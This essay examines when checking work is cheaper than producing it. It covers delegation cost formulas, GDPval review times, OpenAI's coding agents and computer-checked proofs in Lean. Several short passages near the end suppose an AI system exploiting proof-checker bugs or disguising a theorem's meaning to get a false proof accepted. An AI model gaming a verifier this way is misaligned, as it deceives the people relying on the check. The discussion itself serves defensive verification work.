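# Which kinds of work have outputs cheaper to verify than to produce

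## What checking costs and when it pays

Verification, or checking, means deciding whether a finished output meets its requirements. Editors, auditors, referees and software testers do it for a living. Its cost varies widely and does not depend only on the cost of producing the output. This matters more now that AI systems produce drafts, code and analyses for very little money, because a person often still has to check the results.

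*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei's essay on which tasks suit AI training, gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, about as hard, and harder. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a filled grid mostly means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again. A new diet, such as Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli, takes seconds to propose but years to check.

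Testing a diet can take years. PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet with 7,447 participants, began in 2003 and stopped in December 2010, according to *Longitudinal association of changes in diet with changes in body weight*. Even that did not settle the matter, because the investigators had to retract and re-analyse the trial over concerns that included randomisation at two of its 11 sites. The Cochrane review *Mediterranean-Style Diet for the Primary and Secondary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* found fewer strokes in the re-analysed data, but little or no effect on deaths.

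The verification ratio is the effort of checking an output divided by the effort a competent person needs to produce it. It is perhaps a thirtieth for the sudoku, about one for the sum, and so large for the diet that the figure means little. Ordinary work can also have a ratio above one. Wei points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The ratio also depends on what the checker has available. With an answer key, marking a competition problem takes seconds, and a good set of tests makes checking a program similarly quick. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, so doing this is worthwhile mainly when many outputs must meet the same specification, meaning the same statement of what the output should do or be.

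Checks are also sometimes wrong. The miss rate of a check is the share of defective outputs that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. For long outputs, people often define the miss rate as the share of individual defects missed, which can give a very different figure. A checker can usually reduce the work by accepting a higher miss rate. For example, re-adding only the last 90 columns of the 900-digit sum takes a tenth of the time but misses about nine in ten single-digit errors.

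### The cost of delegating one task

Suppose a person hands a task to a machine, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result fails the check. The expected cost is

G + V + rP + eL

G is the cost of machine production and V is the cost of checking, and the person pays both every time. P is the cost of a person doing the task, which is paid only for the share r of outputs that the check rejects. L is the loss from a defective output that passes the check, and e is the share of all outputs that are defective and pass.

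One more quantity decides whether this is a good deal: the acceptance rate, the share of delegated outputs that are good enough to use. Call it a. A perfect check rejects every defective output and nothing else, so r = 1 − a and e = 0, and delegation costs G + V + (1 − a)P. Doing the task by hand costs P. Delegation is cheaper when G + V is less than aP, or

(G + V)/P < a

When machine production takes almost no time or money, the left side reduces to the verification ratio. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work (roughly what OpenAI's graders needed for professional deliverables), delegating saves time when the machine succeeds more than one time in four. With a ratio of a thirtieth, a machine that succeeds only one time in twenty is still worth using. With a ratio of one, as for the long sum, delegating and then checking in full saves nothing, however good the machine is.

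The person could also keep asking the machine for new attempts instead of stepping in after one failure. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, calculates the expected cost of both policies. With unlimited retries it is (G + V)/a, which is below P under exactly the same condition as before. Retrying therefore doesn't change whether to delegate, but it increases the saving when delegation is worthwhile and the loss when it isn't. If G + V is 25 and P is 100, an acceptance rate of 60% gives a cost of 65 with one attempt and about 42 with unlimited attempts, while an acceptance rate of 20% gives 105 and 125. The formula for unlimited retries assumes that attempts succeed independently. If a machine always fails at a particular task, retrying only adds to the cost.

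Cost estimates can easily leave out V, the cost of checking. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of a correct answer from a language model as the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, which excludes the cost of having a person find out which attempts succeeded. That is reasonable on a benchmark with an answer key, but it can mislead badly without one. A model that costs 1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 20, but if each attempt also needs a check costing 24, a correct answer actually costs 500.

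### When the check misses things

Suppose P is 100, G is 1, V is 24 and the acceptance rate is 60%, so 40 of every 100 outputs are defective. A perfect check catches all 40, and the average cost per task is 25 + 40 = 65, whatever L is. A check with a 20% miss rate catches 32 of the defective outputs and passes 8. The average cost is then 25 + 32 + 0.08L, or 57 + 0.08L, and whether that is acceptable depends almost entirely on L.

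| Loss from each passed defect (L) | Delegate, no check | Delegate and check | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41 | 65 | 100 |
| 300 | 121 | 81 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 401 | 137 | 100 |

The best option is different in each row. Below a loss of 175, the check costs more than it saves, and above about 540, doing the task by hand is better. In general, delegation is worthwhile only when (G + V)/P is below 1 − r − eL/P. At a loss of 1,000, the right side is −0.12, so even a free check would not make delegation worthwhile if it missed a fifth of the defective outputs. False alarms matter less here. A false alarm rate of 10% sends 6 good outputs in 100 back for rework and adds 6 to the average cost.

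Baudin (2017) describes a criterion that the quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 for manufacturers, with a tipping point between inspecting no incoming parts and inspecting all of them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar jumps in a mathematical model of a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check. A tiny difference in skill at checking can switch the worker's best policy between manual work, unchecked delegation and checked delegation.

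Their model also separates the worker's loss from the employer's, and I think this is the more worrying part in practice.

 

If the worker bears only 100 of the 1,000 in the last row of the table, they face the costs in the first row. They then delegate without checking, which is the employer's most expensive option.

These calculations assume that the person's own work is flawless, which makes manual work look better than it is. If 5% of the person's outputs are also defective, and each defect causes the same loss, then at L = 1,000 manual work costs 150 and checked delegation costs 153. The loss at which manual work becomes the better choice rises from about 540 to about 935.

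Feedback delay, the time between an output's delivery and its defects showing, makes these quantities harder to estimate. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the cost of verification as the checker's wage multiplied by this delay and divided by the checker's experience. They reason that the checker remains liable until an error is detected, which takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Making the cost strictly proportional to the delay is a modelling choice, and it merges the labour of checking (V) with the loss from late discoveries (eL). But a long delay does give a defect more time to do damage, and it keeps the checker from learning the miss rate.

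### Certificates and universal claims

A producer can sometimes make checking cheaper by handing over more than the answer. A certificate is extra material, such as a proof, that makes the correctness of an output quick to check. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, illustrate the idea with greatest common divisors. Suppose a program reports that 18 is the largest number that divides both 252 and 198. Two divisions confirm that 18 divides both, but not that nothing larger does. Now suppose the program also supplies the equation

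18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198

A program that gives 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 can also return the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 as a certificate. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the right-hand side, so it must divide 18 and cannot be larger than 18. Since 18 itself divides both numbers, the user can be sure of the answer without knowing how the program found it. Certificates also exist for prime numbers and for many optimisation problems, where a phone might verify a solution that took a powerful computer to find, as Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*.

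The user still has to trust the checker, which can be wrong even when it is short. Alkassar and colleagues studied an algorithm that pairs up points in a network along its links. The algorithm takes 15 pages to describe and implement, while its checker fits on one. When they set out to prove the checker correct, they discovered that it never tested whether the proposed pairs were links in the network. Even so, a page of code is short enough to verify formally, which is a good reason to prefer it to 15 pages.

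The hard part of the divisor example was checking that no larger number works. That is a universal claim, like the claim that a piece of work has no flaws. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it means covering every case, by exhaustion or by argument. Whether a checker has to confirm a claim of this kind depends on the specification. Wei observes that a layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram is working properly, which seems right for the visible functions. But nobody can confirm by clicking around that the site has no security holes.

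In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether the numbers from 1 to n can be split into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Such a split exists for n = 7,824, and a computer can check one in a second. Proving that none exists for n = 7,825 took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which they compressed to a 68-gigabyte certificate.

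Anyone can show that a Sudoku puzzle with 17 starting digits can have a unique solution by producing such a puzzle, and enthusiasts have collected about 49,000. In *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku*, McGuire, Tugemann and Civario (2012) searched some 5.5 billion grids, using about 7.1 million core hours, to prove that no such puzzle exists with 16. To check whether their program might have missed one, they adapted it to look for 17-digit puzzles and ran it on every grid known to contain one. It found all the known puzzles. This is evidence of a low miss rate, but stronger evidence would require repeating the search.

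### What a clean sample shows

Most work comes without a certificate, and checking every item may take too much effort. The checker can instead check a random sample from a large batch. If every item in the sample passes, the batch's defect rate is probably low, and the checker can quickly calculate how low.

Let p be the defect rate and n the number of items in the sample. Each item is good with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample is clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below p, the sample must be large enough that a batch with a defect rate of p would come up clean at most 5% of the time:

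(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. The exact formula gives 59 items for a defect rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. The trade publications Quality Digest and Process Excellence Network give the same figures for factory testing. Conversely, if n items are all clean, the upper limit on the defect rate is about 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urges surgeons to remember this limit when they read reports of operations with no complications.

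Checking a random sample of 299 outputs from a batch of 10,000 takes about 3% as much work as checking them all. But even if the sample has no defects, the batch could still contain nearly 100, which may be tolerable for product descriptions but is not for drug doses. Good producers can also fail the test. If a producer's true defect rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 299 will contain at least one defect about a quarter of the time. Only checking the whole batch can establish that it has no defects.

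The calculation needs a random sample. In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook (2010) imagines proofreading 20 pages of a book without finding a typo, which puts the limit on the share of pages with typos at 15%. A reader replied that if the early chapters had received more editing than the late ones, the first 20 pages would be a poor guide to the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the check catches every defect in the items it covers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives two questions to ask whenever a study reports no harms, and one is how thorough the detection was. If the check misses 20% of defects, a defect rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the number of items that must pass rises from 299 to 373. A checker who doesn't know the miss rate can't say how large the sample should be.

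## Professional deliverables: review time against production time

The break-even rule requires knowing how long a professional takes to do a task and how long a professional takes to review someone else's attempt at it. OpenAI measured both for its GDPval benchmark. Patwardhan and colleagues asked people with an average of 14 years' experience to turn pieces of their own work into tasks, each with a written request and often with reference files. The deliverables include spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering designs. Other members of the same occupation then ranked unlabeled deliverables from AI and the human expert.

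For 220 tasks from 44 occupations, experts estimated that they took an average of 404 minutes per task, and reviewers validated these estimates. The grading software logged an average of 109 minutes per review. The verification ratio (review divided by production) is therefore 0.27 in time and 0.24 in wages ($86 against $361).

Both times are approximate. Another table in the paper gives a mean production time of about 9.5 hours for these tasks, which would lower the ratio to 0.19. The review time covers each grader's first look at a task, so it includes reading the request and the reference files, which someone delegating their own work would already know. Graders also had to read at least two deliverables. But they could compare the AI's version with an expert's, which makes a wrong total or a missing section easier to notice. An ordinary reviewer can't do this and might need longer to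 be as accurate.

### One attempt, then do it by hand

The paper's "try 1 time, then fix it" calculation is the general cost formula with a perfect check. For GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 44 minutes less than working unaided, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast. The table gives the paper's results for four OpenAI models.

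| Model | Win rate | Speed with review and failures left out | Speed with one attempt | Speed with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The "naive" speed in the third column is 404 minutes divided by the model's own running time. It ranks the models in exactly the wrong order. GPT-4o is the fastest by this measure, but an expert who relies on it works more slowly than one who doesn't use it. Making GPT-5 instantaneous would raise its speedup from 1.12 to 1.14, whereas five more percentage points of win rate would raise it to 1.19. Patwardhan and colleagues gained those five points by telling the model, in a longer prompt, to convert its files to images and check them for formatting errors before handing them over.

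The calculation multiplies an average failure rate by an average production time, which probably overstates the time saved, because the models' win rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 100-minute tasks and 20% of 700-minute tasks, with equal numbers of each. The average failure rate is 60% and the average production time is 400 minutes, which gives 240 minutes of rework per task. The actual figure is 300, because most of the failures are on the long tasks. With the same 113.5 minutes for the model and the review, delegation would take about 414 minutes on average, a loss of 14 minutes instead of the apparent saving of 46.

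Other simplifications understate the models' speed-up. The formula adds the full 404 minutes for every failure, even if the expert could repair the draft. If repairs took half as long as starting again, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.7. Some failures, such as a missing file or a corrupted page, are also obvious and don't need a 109-minute review. The comparison also leaves out any review of the human's work, although in many offices a supervisor would read it. Adding 109 minutes to every piece of manual work raises GPT-5's figure to 1.20.

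The requests are unusually complete. Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, and when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. Someone has to write the full version, and an extra half hour spent on it would use up most of the 44 minutes that GPT-5 saves.

### When the reviewer misses defects

GDPval has no answer key, so it can't show how often reviewers miss errors, but it does show that they often disagree. Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other a winner. Two graders picking winners at random, each favouring the model 39% of the time, would agree about 52% of the time. So for many deliverables, whether the work is good enough depends partly on who reviews it.

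Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of the deliverables that fall short and never rejects a good one. Of every 100 GPT-5 deliverables, 61 fall short. The reviewer catches about 49 of them and passes 12. The expected time is now

4.5 + 109 + 0.488 × 404 ≈ 311 minutes

When the reviewer misses needed rework, delegation appears to save 93 minutes a task, compared with 44 minutes with a perfect reviewer. The extra 49 minutes are the rework that nobody does because the reviewer didn't see the need for it. A firm that tracked only hours would conclude that the less careful reviewer was more productive.

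On average, 0.12 defective outputs per task also get through. The saving disappears once the harm from each one is worth more than 93/0.122, or about 765 minutes of expert time. That is nearly 13 hours, almost twice as long as the task takes. An error in a contract or a treatment plan can easily do that much harm, though a clumsy slide in an internal presentation rarely does.

Checking the output also has to beat using it unchecked, which it does only when a missed defect would waste more than about 630 minutes. Delegating a task to GPT-5 and checking the result was therefore the best option only when that loss was between 630 and 765 minutes. This range is very narrow, and most tasks would have been better done by hand or delegated without a check.

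### A win is a stricter standard than usable work

The analysis so far counts a deliverable as defective if the grader preferred the human expert's, but many employers would accept worse work than the expert's. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the experts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". They preferred the model's version in about 23% of ratings and judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%.

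If only those 29% are unusable, the share of GPT-5's output that needs redoing drops from 61% to about 18%, and the speed-up with one attempt and a perfect check rises from 1.12 to about 2.2. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the client's standard. For routine work, whether the client would have preferred an expert's version is often the wrong standard.

Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, or roughly one in 55 of everything it produced. This category covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. The paper acknowledges that its time and cost estimates leave out the damage from such mistakes.

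A rough estimate, using the looser standard, assumes that reviewers miss 20% of bad deliverables, a rate nobody measured, and that an ordinary one they miss takes 404 minutes to redo. A catastrophic failure then gets through in about one task in 270. Delegation is still worthwhile unless such a failure costs more than about $54,000, or about 1,000 hours of expert time at the wages in the paper. That margin is comfortable for marketing copy but not for medical advice.

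### The same sum for 2026 models

Scores on GDPval rose quickly, from 39.0% for GPT-5 in the GDPval paper to 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026). The GPT-5.5 figure counts both wins and ties. The GPT-5 figure probably does too, although the paper defines its win rate as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's. Its 39.0% is almost identical to the 38.8% that TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* took from the benchmark's headline chart, and the paper counts ties in the 47.6% that the same chart shows for Claude Opus 4.1.

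The next table repeats the calculation with the newer rates. It keeps GPT-5's running time, the 404 minutes for production and the 109 minutes for review, because OpenAI's April figures don't include new timings. The last column assumes a 20% miss rate.

| Model | Wins or ties | Speed with one attempt and a perfect check | Cost of an escaped defect at which manual work becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
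| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.1× | 13 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.6× | 47 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.1× | 96 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.3× | 133 hours |

Review now takes up most of the time spent on a task, 109 of about 174 minutes with GPT-5.5. If the expert reviewed every deliverable at the same pace, even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast.

That makes it very tempting to skip the review, and on these numbers skipping it is often right. With GPT-5.5, review is worthwhile only when a missed defect would do harm equivalent to more than about 22 hours of expert time, up from between 10 and 11 hours with GPT-5. The range in which delegating the work and reviewing the output is the best choice is also much wider than before, from 22 hours to 133.

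The assumption that review time stays constant is the most likely to be wrong. Better deliverables could be quicker to approve, but their remaining errors could be harder to find. If a careful review of GPT-5.5's work took twice as long, the speed-up would fall from 2.3 to 1.4.

OpenAI's results for its later models are harder to use here. *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports a variant of the benchmark that rates models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, so under the usual Elo formula Sol would win about 81% of their comparisons. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how often an expert would accept Sol's work.

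OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on harder professional tests instead, including 40.9% on the company's internal data science tasks. If that score is an acceptance rate, checking has to take less than 41% as long as doing the work for the model to save time, about the same limit as for GPT-5 on GDPval. A stronger model may not have a higher acceptance rate if people give it harder work.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

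OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers work that the company's researchers delegated to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's estimates of how often the agents finished without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

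By the break-even rule, if the agent's own cost were negligible, delegating a three-hour task would have saved a researcher time on average only if checking took less than 41 minutes in March, or 83 minutes in October. If review took 0.27 times as long as production, as in GDPval, delegating these tasks would have lost time in March and made researchers about 1.2 times as fast in October.

The estimates also vary by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. At a ratio of 0.27, monitoring would be well worth delegating, while serving code would narrowly fail the test.

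The real ratios could easily reverse that ranking. If an agent reports a fault in a training run, a researcher can look at the fault, but a full check of a report that nothing is wrong means going through the whole run again. That could take nearly as long as monitoring the run, in which case even a 79% success rate would be too low. Serving code might be quick to check if good tests already exist, and a 25% success rate could then be enough.

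The agents' own cost isn't negligible either. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per GDPval task, but the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. However, a researcher who steps in halfway through a failed task may not have to start again, so a failure can waste less work than the rule assumes. In OpenAI's earlier results, from September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI.

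OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement could come from better choices about which tasks to hand over. Those choices save just as much time as a better model does, but a team that planned around the 46% without the same judgement would be disappointed.

Outputs counted as successes can also contain defects that nobody has found yet. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. The harm from a missed defect therefore depends partly on how much work people or agents build on the output before someone finds the defect.

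## Mathematical proofs: checking by referees and by computer

In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from a release of 722 mathematics papers. About 45% of the papers included code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, that none of the three did. This is weak evidence that Lean helps, because all three withdrawals had the same cause and more than half of the papers had no code anyway. Much stronger evidence came in November, when mathematicians confirmed within a day that a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, too long for anyone to read in that time, was correct.

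### Referees and the Kepler conjecture

Journals have traditionally relied on referees, other mathematicians who read a proof and try to fill in the steps the author left out. In 1993, for example, a referee's questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Wiles needed about a year, and help from Richard Taylor, to repair the gap.

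Other errors get through. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, published a theorem with Mikhail Kapranov. Carlos Simpson posted a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky didn't accept that the theorem was false until 2013. Experiences like this led him to take up computer proof checking.

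De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians' proofs are often incomplete and frequently contain small mistakes. This is plausible, but it isn't a measurement, and famous cases don't show how often referees miss mistakes. Measuring that would require a random sample of published proofs and a check far more reliable than refereeing. Until recently, that would have taken too much work.

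The Kepler conjecture shows how much work refereeing a proof can take. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't certify all of it and had no energy to continue. The journal published the paper anyway in 2005.

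The 99% was a judgement rather than an error rate. The referees could follow the text, but the computer calculations covered a huge number of cases, and a counterexample in any one of them would have refuted the conjecture. Hales then organised a formal proof, which a computer checks down to the basic rules of logic, and his team finished it in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Hales had worked on the original proof for about six years, partly with his student Samuel Ferguson. Even if both had worked on it full time throughout, the original took at most about 12 work-years, so the verification ratio was at least about 1.7.

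### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Hales's team used two older ones, but Lean is now the most popular among mathematicians. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is enough to show how Lean works.

First, someone has to define "even". In Lean's library, a number n is even if there is some k with n = k + k. The formal statement then uses this definition:

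∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)

In words, for all natural numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. At this point Lean has checked only that the sentence makes sense, so it would also accept a false one.

Lean gives every object a type, and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The proof that m + n is even is therefore a function that takes m, n and the two proofs of evenness, which supply numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b. It returns a + b, along with a proof that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). The expression for this function is the proof term.

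A small program called the kernel then checks the term piece by piece. Where the term applies a proof of "P implies Q" to another term, the kernel confirms that the other term is a proof of P and records the result as a proof of Q. If every piece fits and the type of the whole term matches the statement, the kernel accepts the theorem. This check doesn't require searching for a proof or understanding the idea behind one.

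People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write short commands called tactics, which other parts of Lean turn into a term. One tactic can do the arithmetic in this example. The kernel checks the finished term, so it can catch errors even if those other parts have bugs or the author is an unreliable AI system. A proof term is therefore a certificate like the one that accompanied the greatest common divisor, and the kernel is the short program that checks it.

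Every computer-checked proof relies on a library of existing results and a short list of axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by more than 700 contributors, and a new proof can cite any of them. Lean has three standard axioms, including a version of the axiom of choice. An author could add a fourth that asserts the theorem itself, and the kernel would accept the resulting "proof", so a careful user asks Lean to list the axioms that a theorem depends on.

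### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function ζ encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that every zero of ζ has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files and no paper. Someone reading a line a minute would need about 140 working years to finish it.

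The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification follows four questions from Buzzard's post: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives times for many of the individual checks, which he ran at MIT with Claude Code.

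| What could be wrong | How people checked it | When, or how long it took |
|---|---|---|
| The statement or its definitions | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted them in Mathlib | Before the proof existed |
| Missing or broken files | Dozens of people compiled the code | Sutherland's compile finished at 16:43 UTC on release day |
| A proof of some other statement | Two programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's statement | Under 4 minutes for the faster program |
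| An extra assumption | Lean listed the axioms, and only the three standard ones appeared | Release day |
| A faulty kernel | Several independently written kernels rechecked the proof | 3 minutes and 28 minutes for the two that Sutherland timed |

People had to use judgement mainly in the first row. The interactive map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two files contain the entire claim; the other 175,185 contain only supporting proof. Mathlib's two-line definition of the hypothesis says that if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib supplies one and the definition excludes that point.

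A reader also has to trust that Mathlib defines ζ correctly. Loeffler and Stoll described the definition and the formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before anyone had a proof. Mathlib also contains proofs that its ζ has familiar properties, such as the value −½ at 0 and zeros at −2, −4 and −6. A badly wrong definition would be unlikely to have such properties.

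The comparison in the third row guards against a subtler problem, which is that an author could give a familiar name or symbol a new meaning somewhere in the 17 million lines, so that the final theorem looked like the Riemann hypothesis but meant something else. The separate file imports only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code can affect its meaning. The kernels likewise checked an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code.

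Two kernels bundled with Lean did not process the proof because they didn't support one construction in it, and another reached its step limit on five files until Sutherland raised the limit. None of them found an error. The official kernel was still checking the exported proof at 22:05 UTC, although it had already accepted all the files one at a time.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which finished without errors on 21 November. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, also made with Claude. By 26 November, Rubinstein had compiled it, and six kernels had accepted it in a five-hour run.

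The faster kernel in the table used 64 processor threads for just over three minutes, or about three and a half processor-hours. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes figures from a project that used Lean to verify the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. Building the project's library took over 240,000 processor-hours. A build involves more than rechecking a finished proof, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. As with the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples, checking many cases by calculation can take far more computation than checking a general argument that covers them all.

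### Who pays for the formal proof

Checking a proof by computer takes little effort only once a formal proof exists. For the Kepler conjecture, people wrote the formal proof after the mathematics was finished, so the 20 work-years count as checking. When an AI system writes the Lean code, most of this work becomes part of producing the proof, so V falls and G rises in the earlier formula.

Formal proofs used to be several times as long as ordinary ones. Around 2000, the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk found that the formal versions of some mathematical texts had files about four times as large as the originals. AI-written proofs can be far longer. Hales reports that the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000. The original paper has 17 pages, so even the shorter version has nearly 12,000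 lines per page of the original, although many presumably prove background results that the paper only cites.

Speed has changed even more. The Kepler team produced about 100 lines per person per working day. According to Hales, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, came to 13 million lines in 11 days, more than a million a day. Line counts exaggerate the difference because AI systems write many unnecessary lines. The short version of the Riemann proof, for example, is about a 220th as long as the first. If only one line in 220 of the Fermat proof was necessary, the rate would still be over 5,000 useful lines a day.

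Very long proofs also make a simple check awkward. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Repeating the Riemann check takes about 100 gigabytes, according to Sutherland's instructions. Specialists can obtain such machines, but a typical referee doesn't have one at hand.

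### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 the Lean kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with help from AI and published it.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition. This let an author prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug. More worryingly, a second kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. That copy of nanoda was a week old and had a different bug, which nanoda's developer had since fixed.

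Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had passed. Lean's creator, de Moura, replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, so a second checker is still useful if people keep it up to date. That seems right for accidental errors. If two kernels each had a 1% chance of passing a particular bad proof, and their faults were unrelated, both would pass it only once in 10,000 times. But this calculation fails if a person or an AI system searches for a false proof that both will accept.

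Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. He still spent part of the summer developing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, which most mathematicians take for granted. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Con-leche was also the kernel that needed only three minutes for the Riemann hypothesis.

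This verification is partly circular, because Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof. The compiler used to build con-leche could also have bugs, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language. A false result about the Riemann hypothesis would now have to get past this verified kernel, its translation and several kernels that other people wrote. The remaining risk of error is much smaller than the one the Kepler referees left open.

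### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

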